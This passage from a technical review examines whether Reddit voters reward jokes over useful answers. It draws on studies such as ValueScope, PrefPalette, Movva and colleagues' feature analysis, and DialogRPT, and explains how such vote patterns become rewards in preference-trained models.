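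*Humour appreciation in the subreddit r/wheredidthesodago* (Schneebeli, 2025) covers all 361 posts from 2018 in a forum where people put funny captions on infomercial clips. Posts averaged 11,523 points when the caption had nothing to do with what the clip showed, and 7,437 when it described the clip. Posts about taboo subjects such as sex, death and drugs averaged 11,409, compared with 7,832 for the rest. Caption length had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.06).

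But 17 of the clips appeared more than once with different captions, and among these the pattern disappeared. The most incongruous caption scored highest for six clips and the least incongruous for another six, while the other five clips had equally incongruous captions. Taboo captions scored higher four times and lower five times. Seventeen clips are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the repeats were posted at different times. Still, the higher averages may have been due as much to the clips as to the captions.

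The r/Jokes task in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* is evidence that votes for jokes are not mostly noise, though these results might suggest they are. The task covers 76 million votes and compares jokes of similar length, format and topic. The researchers had language models propose criteria for a good joke and score every joke on them. They then compared how well these scores and a model trained directly on the jokes predicted the votes.

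The criteria recovered about 85% of what the trained model could predict, not 85% of the variation in votes. If the trained model picked the higher-scoring of two jokes 70% of the time, 20 points better than guessing, the criteria would pick it about 67% of the time. For stories rated by crowds of readers, the share recovered was only 57%, compared with 85% for jokes, so people's taste in jokes seems easier to put into words than their taste in fiction.

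The two strongest criteria were how shareable the joke is and whether it misleads the reader before a reveal. Either one alone would pick the higher-scoring joke about 61% of the time. Shareability is nearly a synonym for popularity, and the researchers suspect that language models have already learned a good deal about what spreads online. Misdirection is more informative about what voters like, because it describes how the joke works.

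A final question is whether these votes reflect a taste peculiar to Reddit. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a joke-writing system built for a competition. The system generates many jokes and chooses the one people are most likely to prefer. A language model compares two jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor, and a simple statistical model learns which features go with winning.

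They trained this model separately on comparisons from Weller and Seppi's Reddit data, from paid raters, and from users of Humor Arena, a site for comparing jokes written by language models. The table shows how often each version predicted the choices of each group. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
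| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes predicted those votes very well but was useless for the other two groups, while the models trained on the other groups predicted Reddit votes better than chance. Reddit voters therefore seem to share some of the paid raters' sense of humor, but the Reddit model relied on patterns that didn't carry over. Those patterns might reflect a taste in jokes specific to Reddit, or have little to do with funniness. Tikhonov and Ivanov warn that votes also reflect visibility and timing. Differences between the jokes may also have contributed to the failure, since all the ones in Humor Arena are machine-written one-liners.

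Tikhonov and Ivanov used the Humor Arena preferences to choose their jokes for the competition, and they came first in English and Chinese. They also asked a language model directly which of two jokes was better. Its answers matched the Reddit votes 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing and a reason to check such a judge against people before relying on it.

### How common humor is among popular comments

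In ordinary discussions, jokes compete with serious replies. The 2017 model tended to underrate witty closing remarks, which it could identify mainly from replies such as "LOL". More recent studies analyze the comment itself for humor.

Goyal and colleagues collected 16,000 comments, 100 from each of 80 subreddits in 2016 and another 100 from each in 2022. Every comment was a reply to another comment and had a score in the top 5% for its subreddit. They gave GPT-4o each comment, the one it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords to explain the upvotes. Then they grouped similar keywords into "values".

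Humor was the most widespread value, appearing in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. GPT-4o attached it to 6,785 comments, or 42% of the total. Only "relatable" was attached to more comments (7,752), though it appeared in slightly fewer subreddits (77 in 2016 and 75 in 2022). Helpfulness appeared in fewer than 60 subreddits in both years. Conciseness appeared in all 80 in 2016 but in fewer than 60 in 2022.

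This doesn't establish that humor raises scores, because Goyal and colleagues didn't extract values from low-scoring comments. If 42% of those are humorous too, humor makes no difference. They describe their analysis as descriptive rather than causal. They also told GPT-4o that the comments were popular before asking it to explain why, and "humor" is an easy explanation to give.

The number of subreddits is also weaker evidence than it seems. A subreddit needed only one humorous comment in 100 to count, and about 23% of the keywords were wrong, so some subreddits might have qualified through mistakes alone. The 42% is harder to dismiss, and it makes it likely that humor is at least very common among the comments people see first.

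### What happens when a comment gets funnier

Ideally, a test of whether humor raises scores would compare a comment with a funnier version of itself. Park and colleagues built ValueScope to simulate this comparison. They used direct replies to posts in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance between 2019 and 2023.

A language model first rewrites each comment at five levels, from very serious to very humorous, while keeping its meaning. For example, it might add "and sleep with one eye open" to "Keep your lunch in an insulated bag at your desk." A classifier then rates how humorous each version is. Finally, a separate model for each subreddit, trained on real comments and their scores, predicts the score each version would get.

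Write $a$ for the original comment, $a'$ for the rewrite, $\Phi$ for the humor rating and $\Psi$ for the predicted score. ValueScope compares the two changes

$$\Delta\Phi = \Phi(a') - \Phi(a), \qquad \Delta\Psi = \Psi(a') - \Psi(a)$$

Suppose the line about sleeping with one eye open raises a comment's humor rating from 0.2 to 0.6 and its predicted score from 2 to 5. The post, the time and the advice stay the same, so they can't explain the 3-point increase. Averaging over many comments gives a curve for each subreddit that shows the predicted score at each level of humor.

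The method's weak point is that nobody votes on the rewrites, so the results depend on the score predictors, which picked the higher-scoring of two real comments 73.9% of the time on average. When they saw only the text of the comments, they were right about 62% of the time, so much of their accuracy came from the post's title and the time. The rewrites are also imperfect. People who knew the subreddits judged that 86% of the rewrites kept at least roughly the original meaning, and that 71% would fit in the subreddit, compared with 91% of the originals. Because the rewrites keep the content, the method tests the effect of adding humor to a reply, not of replacing an answer with a joke.

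Park and colleagues compared r/askscience, where moderators enforce strict rules and don't allow jokes, with r/asksciencediscussion, a more general forum, and r/shittyaskscience, a parody where people give silly answers on purpose. Surprisingly, they found that r/askscience had by far the strongest preference for humorous comments. Their explanation is that a comment that manages to be funny within the rules is usually very good.

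Moderation could produce this result even if r/askscience voters don't especially like jokes. If moderators removed 95 of every 100 jokes posted there, the five left would probably be good answers with a funny line in them, and they would get high scores. Because the researchers left out deleted comments, the score predictor would learn that humor goes with high scores. Someone who took this as advice and posted a bare joke would most likely see it removed. In the parody forum, nearly everyone is joking, so humor does little to set a comment apart.

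The paper also has conflicting results for r/askscience. In the main text, Park and colleagues report that the subreddit prefers serious comments, in line with its rules. They base this on the highest point of each subreddit's curve, while the finding about humor comes from an appendix that compares whole curves. Both could be true if serious and funny comments on r/askscience each do better than those in between. Until someone tests this with real votes, the result for r/askscience is suggestive at best.

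All four finance forums favored humorous comments over serious ones, and r/wallstreetbets, known for crude jokes and reckless trades, clearly disliked serious comments. Humor mattered less in r/askmen than in r/askwomen or r/asktransgender. In both r/democrats and r/republican, the preference for humor rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023.

### Which communities care about humor and sarcasm

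*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with ValueScope, extended the approach from 13 subreddits to 45 and covered 19 attributes. Nine of these concern style, including humor, sarcasm, directness and verbosity. The other ten are broad human values such as achievement, tradition and stimulation.

Their method also starts with a large language model rewriting a comment in five versions for each attribute, for example from not at all sarcastic to very sarcastic. A small model then learns to identify which of two versions has more of the attribute. These small models were right at least 98% of the time on test comments, but a language model had written those comments too, so they may do worse with human sarcasm.

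A second model then reads a post with two real comments and predicts which one scored higher. As it reads each comment, it gives every attribute a weight, which determines how much that attribute contributes to the prediction. The weights come from the formula

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{19} e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_i$ measures how relevant attribute $i$ seems for that comment. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so an attribute can gain weight only if others lose it. Averaging them over a community's comments gives a profile of what the model pays attention to there.

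| Community | What people post | Most weight | Least weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Stories about obeying silly orders to the letter | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | Photos of themselves, for others to insult | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
| r/2meirl4meirl | Gloomy memes about their own lives | Tradition, humor | Formality, assertiveness |
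| r/AskHistorians | Questions about history | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/femalefashionadvice | Questions about clothes | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |

Among the 45 communities, sarcasm had the most weight in r/MaliciousCompliance and the least in r/HighQualityGifs. Verbosity had the most weight in r/AskHistorians, where people expect thorough answers, and the least in r/NoStupidQuestions.

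Most of this sounds plausible, but a high weight doesn't mean that voters like something. Weights can't be negative, so sarcasm could get a high weight in a community that rewards it or in one that punishes it. It is reasonable to guess that readers of r/MaliciousCompliance enjoy sarcasm, but that guess is based on knowing the community, not on the weight.

For a few communities, Li and colleagues also report scores for the three most influential attributes, on a different scale from the weights, which can't exceed one. Humor scores 7.48 in r/humor, behind stimulation and empathy, and 8.27 in r/blackmirror, a forum about a television series. The score is probably lower in r/humor because the forum is full of jokes, so knowing that a comment is humorous doesn't help much to predict whether it will win. That seems likelier than readers caring more about humor in r/blackmirror.

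Li and colleagues checked some of the weights against real scores, but not those for humor or sarcasm. The correlation between a comment's length and voters' preference was 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. The difference is in the expected direction, but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation. For each of three other attributes, annotators compared 100 pairs of comments from r/AskHistorians. Stimulation, which had a high weight, correlated with preference at 0.10, while security and power, which had low weights, correlated at −0.04 and −0.06. With only 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

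Including all 19 attributes slightly raised the model's average accuracy at picking the higher-scoring comment, from 83.7% to 84.9%. The gain was larger in r/humor, where the nine style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%. This is better evidence than the weights that style matters to voters there, though it doesn't separate humor from the other eight style attributes. Accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023, just after the training data ended, so some of what the model had learned about each community didn't last.

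### Snark

None of these studies measures snark by itself, but some of their results are relevant to it. GPT-4o answered "N/A" for 135 of the 16,000 popular comments in Goyal and colleagues' data, an option for comments it judged undeserving of their upvotes. It cited offensive or derogatory language in 58 of these cases and personal attacks in 25. Goyal and colleagues found dark humor among the rejected comments and suggest that safety training makes such models less likely to credit offensive material. A study that relies on a language model to identify what voters like may therefore miss some of the meaner jokes. Still, the rejected comments were less than 1% of the total, so openly abusive comments were probably rare among the popular ones.

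Goyal and colleagues also compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments on friendliness, a measure that combined older classifiers for politeness, supportiveness and agreement. Friendlier comments were less likely to score high in 76% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016, and in 82% in 2022. This is consistent with snark scoring well, but a comment can be unfriendly by this measure without mocking anybody, for example by simply disagreeing.

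The labels for r/ProgrammerHumor posts include ridicule under superiority theory. Posts that combined superiority with incongruity had the highest estimated scores, followed by incongruity alone and superiority alone. But Kuutila and colleagues compared each group only with spam and posts they didn't understand, and the estimates are too uncertain to rank the groups reliably.

In one pair of comments in PrefPalette's data, a pun scored higher than a snarky comment. Both appeared under an r/humor post about what students used to call the comedian Guz Khan. One person suggested "Gangus Kahn", and another wrote, "I must have missed the part where that was funny."

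## When a joke beats a useful answer

The pun on Guz Khan's name got its votes in a humor forum, where nobody had asked for help, so it wasn't competing with useful answers. In an advice forum, whether a joke outscores a useful answer depends partly on what the joke does.

A joke can replace an answer. Suppose somebody tells the person with the missing lunches only, "Call the police. That's grand theft avocado." If this outscores the advice about HR, voters have favored amusement over information. A joke can also be added to an answer, as in "Keep your lunch in an insulated bag at your desk, and sleep with one eye open." All of the advice is still there, so the person asking loses nothing if voters prefer the funnier version. Sometimes the question isn't serious. Someone who asks which sandwich would win a knife fight wants a joke, and a serious answer would probably disappoint them.

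Humor competes with informativeness only when a joke replaces an answer, and most of the evidence on humor doesn't isolate those cases. ValueScope's rewrites add humor to comments while keeping their content. Readers go to r/Jokes for jokes rather than answers. The popular comments that GPT-4o classified as humorous could contain any kind of joke, including ones that didn't replace an answer.

### Why easy comments may collect more votes

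Paul Graham, who launched the programmer and startup forum Hacker News in 2007, gave an early explanation of why light material does well when users vote. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (2009), he wrote that it takes readers some effort to decide whether a new theorem deserves an upvote, and less to decide about an amusing cartoon. A rant with a rallying cry for a title takes no effort, because people upvote it without reading it. He called this the fluff principle: on a news site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless somebody acts to prevent it.

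A joke can outscore a useful answer even if nobody prefers jokes. Suppose 1,000 people open the lunch thread. The joke takes two seconds to read, so 900 of them read it, and 10% of those upvote it, for 90 votes. The long answer is just as visible, but only 250 people finish it, and 30% of those upvote it, for 75 votes. To tie, the answer would need another 50 people to finish it, or upvotes from 36% of the original 250.

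Reddit's "best" sort wouldn't correct this, because it uses only the votes people cast, and those who gave up halfway through the answer didn't vote. With no downvotes, both comments are 100% upvoted, but the joke has more upvotes. The lower bound of the Wilson interval is 0.959 for the joke and 0.951 for the answer, so the joke ranks higher, where even more people will see it.

Graham stated the principle for links but made a different argument about comments. He thought that long, mistaken arguments were rare and that the most dangerous kind of stupid comment was the dumb joke. A short comment has little room for information, so people who want theirs to stand out try to be funny, most easily with a witty put-down. Dumb jokes also spread, unlike bad links, because people reply to them with more dumb jokes. He suggested making people wait before replying to a comment, with a longer wait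 if a program predicted that the comment was poor.

All this is one site owner's experience, and some of it counts against the principle. Graham had expected to need weighted votes to keep junk off Hacker News's front page, but the links stayed about as good as they were at the start while weekday visitors rose from about 1,600 to 22,000. He wasn't sure why. The site also banned common kinds of fluff, such as pictures of kittens, so this wasn't a pure test of voting. He was less happy with the comments and thought the typical one might have become somewhat worse. On other sites, easier reading doesn't always earn higher scores either, since longer replies on Stack Exchange tend to get more upvotes. To test the principle on Reddit comments, researchers would need to know how many people read each comment to the end, and scores don't show that.

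### Finding features without choosing them first

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; preprint October 2025) provides the most direct evidence on jokes in place of answers. Movva and colleagues used a program to find the qualities that separate winning replies from losing ones in seven preference datasets, including SHP-2. Studies such as PrefPalette start with a list of qualities like humor and sarcasm, but here the program found the joke feature without anyone specifying it in advance.

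The program first turns each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one reply's embedding from the other's shows how the two differ, but not in a form people can read. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features. It is called sparse because it can use only about four features for a typical pair. Because of this limit, the network does best if each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs. People can often recognize such differences, for example that one reply uses slang and the other doesn't.

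Each feature's sign shows which reply has more of a trait. In the lunch pair, a feature for joking might be +2 if the joke is reply A and −2 if it is reply B. If the replies don't differ in the trait, the value is zero.

To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of replies in which the feature is especially strong and describes how the two replies differ. It does this five times, with a different sample of pairs each time. A smaller language model then takes each description and judges which reply it fits better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's actual values, and drop the feature if that match could be due to chance. On the Reddit data, 25 of the 32 features remained.

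Finally, a regression estimates how each feature is related to winning:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the replies, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Including $\ell$ controls for length, so $\beta$ measures whether jokes win more often than other replies of the same length. Because $\beta$ is hard to interpret, the researchers convert it to a win-rate change, which is the difference between how often a reply is expected to win when it has the feature and when the other reply has it.

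They also filtered SHP-2 before starting. The winning comment needed at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser, and no subreddit could supply more than 1,000 pairs. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions, because correctness may decide those and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. (One line in the appendix describes this filter the wrong way round, as removing subjective pairs.)

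The filters limit what the results can show about jokes. A win by 90 to 75, as in the invented example, wouldn't qualify, so if easy comments mostly win by small margins, the data would exclude most of those wins. The cap gives a small forum as much weight as a huge one. Removing objective questions also removes the clearest cases of a joke displacing information, where the losing comment is the right answer.

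### How jokes did on Reddit

The table shows ten of the 25 Reddit features.

| What the reply does | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives concise, direct advice | +31% | 19% |
| Gives a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29% | 20% |
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10% | 18% |
| Answers directly with relevant substance | +8% | 18% |
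| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8% | 12% |
| Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |
| Omits measurements, exact data and links | +7% | 10% |
| Makes a joke or one-liner instead of giving detailed guidance | +3% | 11% |
| Makes a curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice | −3% | 10% |
| Gives a brief reply with no substance | −12% | 8% |

A win-rate change of +3% is small. Between two otherwise evenly matched replies, the joke would win about 51.5% of the time.

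The effect is also almost certainly not significant. Because they tested 25 features, Movva and colleagues required a p-value below 0.002, and only 12 features met that standard. Fifteen features have a larger effect than the joke, whether positive or negative. A smaller effect can be significant if the feature is common enough, but the joke feature occurs in only 11% of pairs, and roughly adjusting for frequency still leaves it well outside the top 12. The same is true of the dismissive quip, so this data gives no good reason to think that snark wins or loses votes.

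With length held constant, a joke in place of guidance does about as well as its competition. If votes measured helpfulness, it would probably lose badly, so this result casts doubt on SHP's labels. Brief replies with no substance do lose, with a win-rate change of −12%, which is 15 points below witty replies. This gap suggests that voters may accept humor as a partial substitute for information, but that reading is tentative because Movva and colleagues didn't test the comparison and the two features probably overlap.

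Anecdotes and encouragement are a bigger rival to guidance here than jokes are. Replies that offer them gain 10%, and this difference occurs in more pairs. In the lunch thread, someone might write that the same thing happened at their old job and that it does get better. A definitive answer gains 8% whether or not the facts justify the certainty. Informal language gains 7%, as does leaving out data and links. But concise, direct advice has the largest effect by far, apart from one that mixes explanations with anecdotes.

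Some of the results seem to contradict each other. The feature for a long, detailed explanation or anecdote gains 29%, while the feature for detailed explanations in several sentences loses 10%. A few words can't fully describe a pattern in 1,536 numbers, and Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point for reading the pairs themselves.

The joke feature has this problem too. The main text describes it as a witty joke or one-liner "instead of advice", but the appendix describes it as one "instead of detailed guidance". "Label the box 'Kevin's biopsy'" is both a joke and brief advice, so it fits only the appendix's description. If many of the jokes were like that one, voters weren't always choosing a joke over advice.

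Movva and colleagues also computed the feature from the two replies alone, leaving out the question because including the post didn't consistently improve the predictions. A one-liner about sandwiches in a knife fight therefore counts the same as one about a stolen lunch, and some of the 3% may come from threads where a joke was the best possible answer.

Together, the 25 features predict the winner on Reddit with an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.833 for a reward model trained on the same pairs. That is about 65% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The remaining 35% could come partly from kinds of humor that none of the features describes.

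Movva and colleagues wrote in the preprint's heading for the Reddit table that 12 features "affect" preference. They changed the word to "predict" for the conference version, which is more accurate. In both versions, they warn that the features may not cause people to prefer a reply and note that a model can learn them anyway.

### Voters and annotators

Movva and colleagues write in their abstract that Reddit users prefer jokes. The 3% figure doesn't support that claim, but a second analysis, which compares five of the datasets, supports it better. The researchers chose 12 general descriptions of replies, one of which was making a flippant joke instead of giving substantive advice. A language model then judged which reply fit each description better in 10,000 random pairs per dataset.

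With length held constant, such jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to two unnamed language models and vote for the better reply. They lowered it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations with an AI assistant. Arena users strongly favored informal language, but it had the largest negative effect of all the descriptions on PRISM, a dataset of choices by about 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Preferences on Reddit and Arena tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and a dataset called Community Alignment.

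People vote on Reddit and Arena because they feel like it, whereas researchers recruited the annotators for the other three. Perhaps people who vote for their own reasons want entertainment. Or perhaps annotators enjoy jokes just as much but choose the reply they think they should, because their job is to judge answers.

Some evidence suggests that annotators judge answers out of a sense of duty. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) measures which traits go with winning on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means that a trait doesn't predict the winner. In MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged the same pairs, annotators favored formal language, with values from 0.10 to 0.13. GPT-4 Turbo favored it more, at 0.17. People rarely choose formal language when they are enjoying themselves, so this looks like a judgment about what a proper answer should be. But annotators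 may also actually want formality from an assistant, as they might from a bank.

The same study's Chatbot Arena results are some evidence against the idea that volunteers mainly want entertainment. The most favored traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Humor was not among the five most favored or five most disfavored traits, and the most disfavored was concision (−0.09).

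That last result also shows a limitation of holding length constant. A flippant one-liner on Arena may do better than other replies of the same length and still lose most of its contests, because short replies do badly there. The 3% figure for Reddit also assumes equal length, so it doesn't measure how jokes compare with detailed answers in actual threads, where the answer is usually much longer.

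Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured how human a reply sounds, which is related to informality. Their measure, HumT, uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

One measure of how human text sounds gives "Hello!" a positive value, because people say it, and computer code a negative one. By that measure, the preferred replies in five preference datasets sounded less human on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. For greetings in PRISM, the preferred replies sounded more human, but that difference wasn't significant.

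In SHP, one of the five datasets, the less human-sounding replies had more votes, so the finding applies to Reddit voters too and can't explain how they differ from annotators. HumT also doesn't measure humor. Texts with high values tend to use the word "I" and sound warm, while those with low values tend to be long and analytical. A deadpan remark about a biopsy could easily score lower than a kind paragraph of advice. Since Cheng and colleagues compared simple averages, the result might also partly reflect a preference for longer replies.

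The researchers trained a language model to sound less human and had annotators compare it with the original on 500 prompts. Annotators chose the new version for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some liked the original because it was friendly and engaging. Others preferred the new version because it left out quips and pleasantries and got to the point. They seem to have been annoyed by the extra words rather than suppressing a wish for jokes.

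Comparing these datasets can't show why jokes do better in some than in others, because the datasets differ in too many ways. People wrote the replies on Reddit, while language models wrote those in HH-RLHF, and perhaps the models' jokes weren't funny. Models also wrote the replies on Arena, where flippant jokes did better, but Arena users ask their own questions, and some may have asked for something silly. In Tulu 3, another dataset that Movva and colleagues analyzed, a serious tone with no humor lowers the win rate by 12%, possibly because some of the prompts called for playfulness.

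Arena users also differ from most Reddit voters because they asked the question themselves and want the answer. Most people who vote in the lunch thread aren't missing a lunch, so they get something from the joke but very little from the advice about HR. They can sensibly upvote the joke even if they would want the advice in the other person's place. Annotators aren't missing a lunch either, but their task is to imagine that they are.

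The same people may also behave differently on different sites. Graham noticed that some people who posted to both Reddit and Hacker News wrote two versions, an angry one for Reddit and a calmer one for Hacker News. If writers adapt to the forum, voters probably do too.

A fairer test would show everyone the same pairs of replies. The JudgeProfile study did this on a tiny scale with the academics' hobbies, and most people preferred the plain list to the joke. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people and randomly assign half to say which reply they would upvote and half to say which better answers the question. If the first group chose many more jokes, the difference would come from the question they were asked.

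### What people post before moderators act

Votes can favor a joke only if moderators leave it up. Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, studied r/AskHistorians, where moderators enforce a rule against jokes, anecdotes and digressions. Gilbert observed the forum for about a year, interviewed 18 members, most of them current or former moderators or recognized experts, and received detailed messages from four more. The moderators also supplied the full log of one popular thread, including the comments they had removed.

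The question in that thread was about old photographs of women in a sex show for soldiers. It received 15,023 upvotes, making it the fifth most popular question in the forum's history. Moderators removed most of the replies. The only two direct replies to the post that remained were a reminder of the rules and a historian's answer, both written by moderators.

The removed comments included several jokes at the women's expense. One imitated a historical answer, describing an invented wartime diet to set up a crude remark about the women's bodies. It is a clear case of a joke replacing an answer, in a forum whose rules forbid jokes. Moderators told Gilbert that leaving such comments up, where people might upvote them, would show a lack of compassion for people in the past.

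The worry about upvotes is a prediction that wasn't measured. The thread was also very unusual, because sexual photographs had drawn in many people who didn't normally read about history. It shows that people will post jokes under a serious question when they can, but not that those jokes would have scored higher than the historian's comment.

The forum's success is evidence to the contrary. It grew from about 594,000 subscribers in April 2017 to more than a million by September 2019 without offering jokes. People in the thread said they had learned from it. Many Reddit users evidently want long, careful answers, at least when someone else has removed the alternatives.

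Votes on r/AskHistorians don't depend only on quality, either. A former moderator who knows African history told Gilbert that questions about Africa and South Asia are rare and tend to get fewer upvotes, so they drop out of sight before an expert notices them. Moderators also described a steady supply of questions about war and weapons. In a 2016 survey of the forum's readers, 81% were male and the average age was 27. SHP compares replies to the same post, so a topic's popularity doesn't decide which reply wins. But it favors popular posts, so readers' interests still affect which questions get into the dataset.

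Moderation has a larger effect on what SHP can show about humor. Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people express in it. If moderators have removed nearly every joke from a history forum, both replies in nearly every pair will be serious, and the pairs can't show whether voters would have chosen a joke. The labels will look like a preference for information among voters, but they will partly reflect the moderators' preference.

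### Wit as part of a good answer

Many good answers are both entertaining and informative. Readers praised the Titanic passenger comment as a joke and as an accurate analogy, and the biopsy label might protect somebody's lunch.

Wit can also help with the problem Graham described. In the invented example, the long answer lost because only 250 people finished it. Suppose the author opens with a funny line about the thief, and 350 people now read to the end. If 30% of them upvote it as before, the answer gets 105 votes, beating the joke's 90, and 100 more people have read the advice. In that case, it is hardly a mistake for a dataset to reward the humor.

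The results from Movva and colleagues can't show how often a joke beats a useful answer. Their joke feature combines the presence of a joke with the absence of detailed guidance, and the 3% is the net effect. The joke could add ten points while the missing guidance subtracts seven, or both effects could be close to zero. None of the 25 Reddit features describes a reply that gives full guidance and is funny.

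Not everyone will welcome a joke, even in an answer that gives complete guidance. Some of Cheng and colleagues' annotators enjoyed a friendly manner that others found excessive. Someone whose sandwiches keep disappearing may like being told to sleep with one eye open, but a parent asking how to tell a child about a death probably wouldn't want a joke with the advice, even if many onlookers upvoted it.

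## What a reward model learns from Reddit votes

A reward model may not reward jokes even if jokes win slightly more of its training pairs than they lose. Movva and colleagues use the term "expressed preference" for a feature that predicts which reply people chose. Researchers can measure an expressed preference from the labels alone, as with the 3% figure for jokes on Reddit. A model has learned that preference only if giving a reply more of the feature raises its reward. To test this, researchers have to give replies to the trained model and compare the rewards.

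### How a pattern in the votes becomes a reward

Suppose jokes compete with serious answers in many otherwise similar pairs and win a share $q$ of them. If a reward model gives each joke $\delta$ more than the serious answer, its average Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs is

$$L(\delta) = -q \log \sigma(\delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\delta)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(\delta) - q$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\delta) = q$, or

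$$\delta = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If jokes win 60% of the pairs, training moves $\delta$ toward 0.41, regardless of why they win. The model's only input is the text, so it can't correct for a joke's position on the page.

The estimates by Movva and colleagues imply a very small reward for jokes on Reddit. In otherwise even contests, a joke would be expected to win 51.5% of the time ($\delta = 0.06$), while concise, direct advice would win about 65.5% of the time ($\delta = 0.64$).

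A model may fail to learn an effect as small as 0.06 from too few examples. About 11% of the Reddit pairs differ in the joke feature, so 10,000 pairs would contain about 1,100 useful ones. With that many, chance typically moves the jokes' share of wins by about 1.5 percentage points, as much as the effect itself. With 385,000 pairs, the size of SHP, chance would typically move it by only a quarter of a point if the pairs were independent, so a model could learn even this weak preference.

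Mistakes in recognizing humor also weaken what a model learns. If jokes win 60% of the time, but half the replies the model classifies as jokes are serious and win 50% of the time, the replies classified as jokes win only 55% of the time. The best $\delta$ then falls from 0.41 to 0.20.

Humor can also correlate with scores only because jokes tend to be short. If short replies win 60% of the time whether or not they are funny, a model that already rewards brevity predicts votes no better by rewarding jokes as well. Conversely, if voters do prefer jokes but the model can't recognize them, it can learn to reward short replies instead.

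A model can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win-rate change of −34%. Movva and colleagues read examples and found the topic in answers to people who wanted an outfit for a formal event or help building a website. The annotators probably objected to its irrelevance rather than to environmentalism, since three-quarters of them described themselves as center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could then penalize sustainability even when someone asks about it. A model trained on Reddit votes could likewise learn to reward jokes from lighthearted threads, such as one about sandwiches in a knife fight, and then reward a joke in a reply to a grieving parent.

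### DialogRPT

Three years before SHP, Microsoft researchers trained ranking models on a much larger set of Reddit votes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues describe these models, called DialogRPT, in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020). Each has about 355 million parameters. One predicts which of two replies has the higher score. Others predict which gets more direct replies, which starts a longer conversation, and which is more likely to be a real human reply to the comment. The researchers used 133 million pairs from 2011 and 2012, including about 41 million for predicting scores.

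Each pair in DialogRPT's data consists of two replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other. The winner had to outscore the loser by a set margin, and a reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the loser. Unlike in SHP, the winner could be the earlier reply. If the lunch joke appears at 9:02 and the advice at 9:25, the joke's win can enter DialogRPT's data but not SHP's. The one-hour limit reduces the advantage of posting early, but 23 minutes can be a big head start in a busy thread.

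On 5,000 test pairs from 2013, DialogRPT's score model picked the higher-scoring reply 68.3% of the time. Predictions from length alone were right 53.1% of the time, and predictions from the average score of a reply's words were right 57.1%. The model had therefore learned much more than a preference for certain lengths or words, but these figures don't show whether it had learned to recognize wit.

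The paper gives no example of a witty reply that the model ranked high. Its main example has five replies to someone who loves NLP (natural language processing), and none of them is a joke. "Me too!" gets a predicted score of 0.17, and an offer of a free textbook gets the highest, 0.61. The textbook reply scores only slightly lower without its link, so the link alone doesn't explain its high score.

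Gao and colleagues also list words that tend to appear in low-scoring replies, including "funny" and "lol". People usually write "lol" in reaction to somebody else's joke, so its place on the list is weak evidence that voters dislike humor. In Zayats and Ostendorf's study, "LOL" was common in replies to well-liked comments. A bare "lol" may score poorly because it adds nothing, even if the joke above it scores very well.

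The score model was much worse at recognizing whether a reply belonged in the conversation. It scored a real reply above a random one from elsewhere on Reddit only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is probably because both replies in each training pair answered the same comment, so they seldom differed in relevance. Such a model might give the line about Kevin's biopsy a similar reward under a question about taxes. SHP's pairs also share a post, so models trained only on SHP could have the same weakness.

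The human evaluation used 1,000 pairs of replies written by DialoGPT, an earlier chatbot model. For each pair, five people chose the reply they would rather send or receive. A combination of the models that predict scores, direct replies and conversation length agreed with people 62.9% of the time. Adding the model for human-sounding replies raised this to 79.2%. Much of the agreement therefore came from avoiding replies that sounded artificial or out of place. The evaluation didn't test humor.

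### SteamSHP

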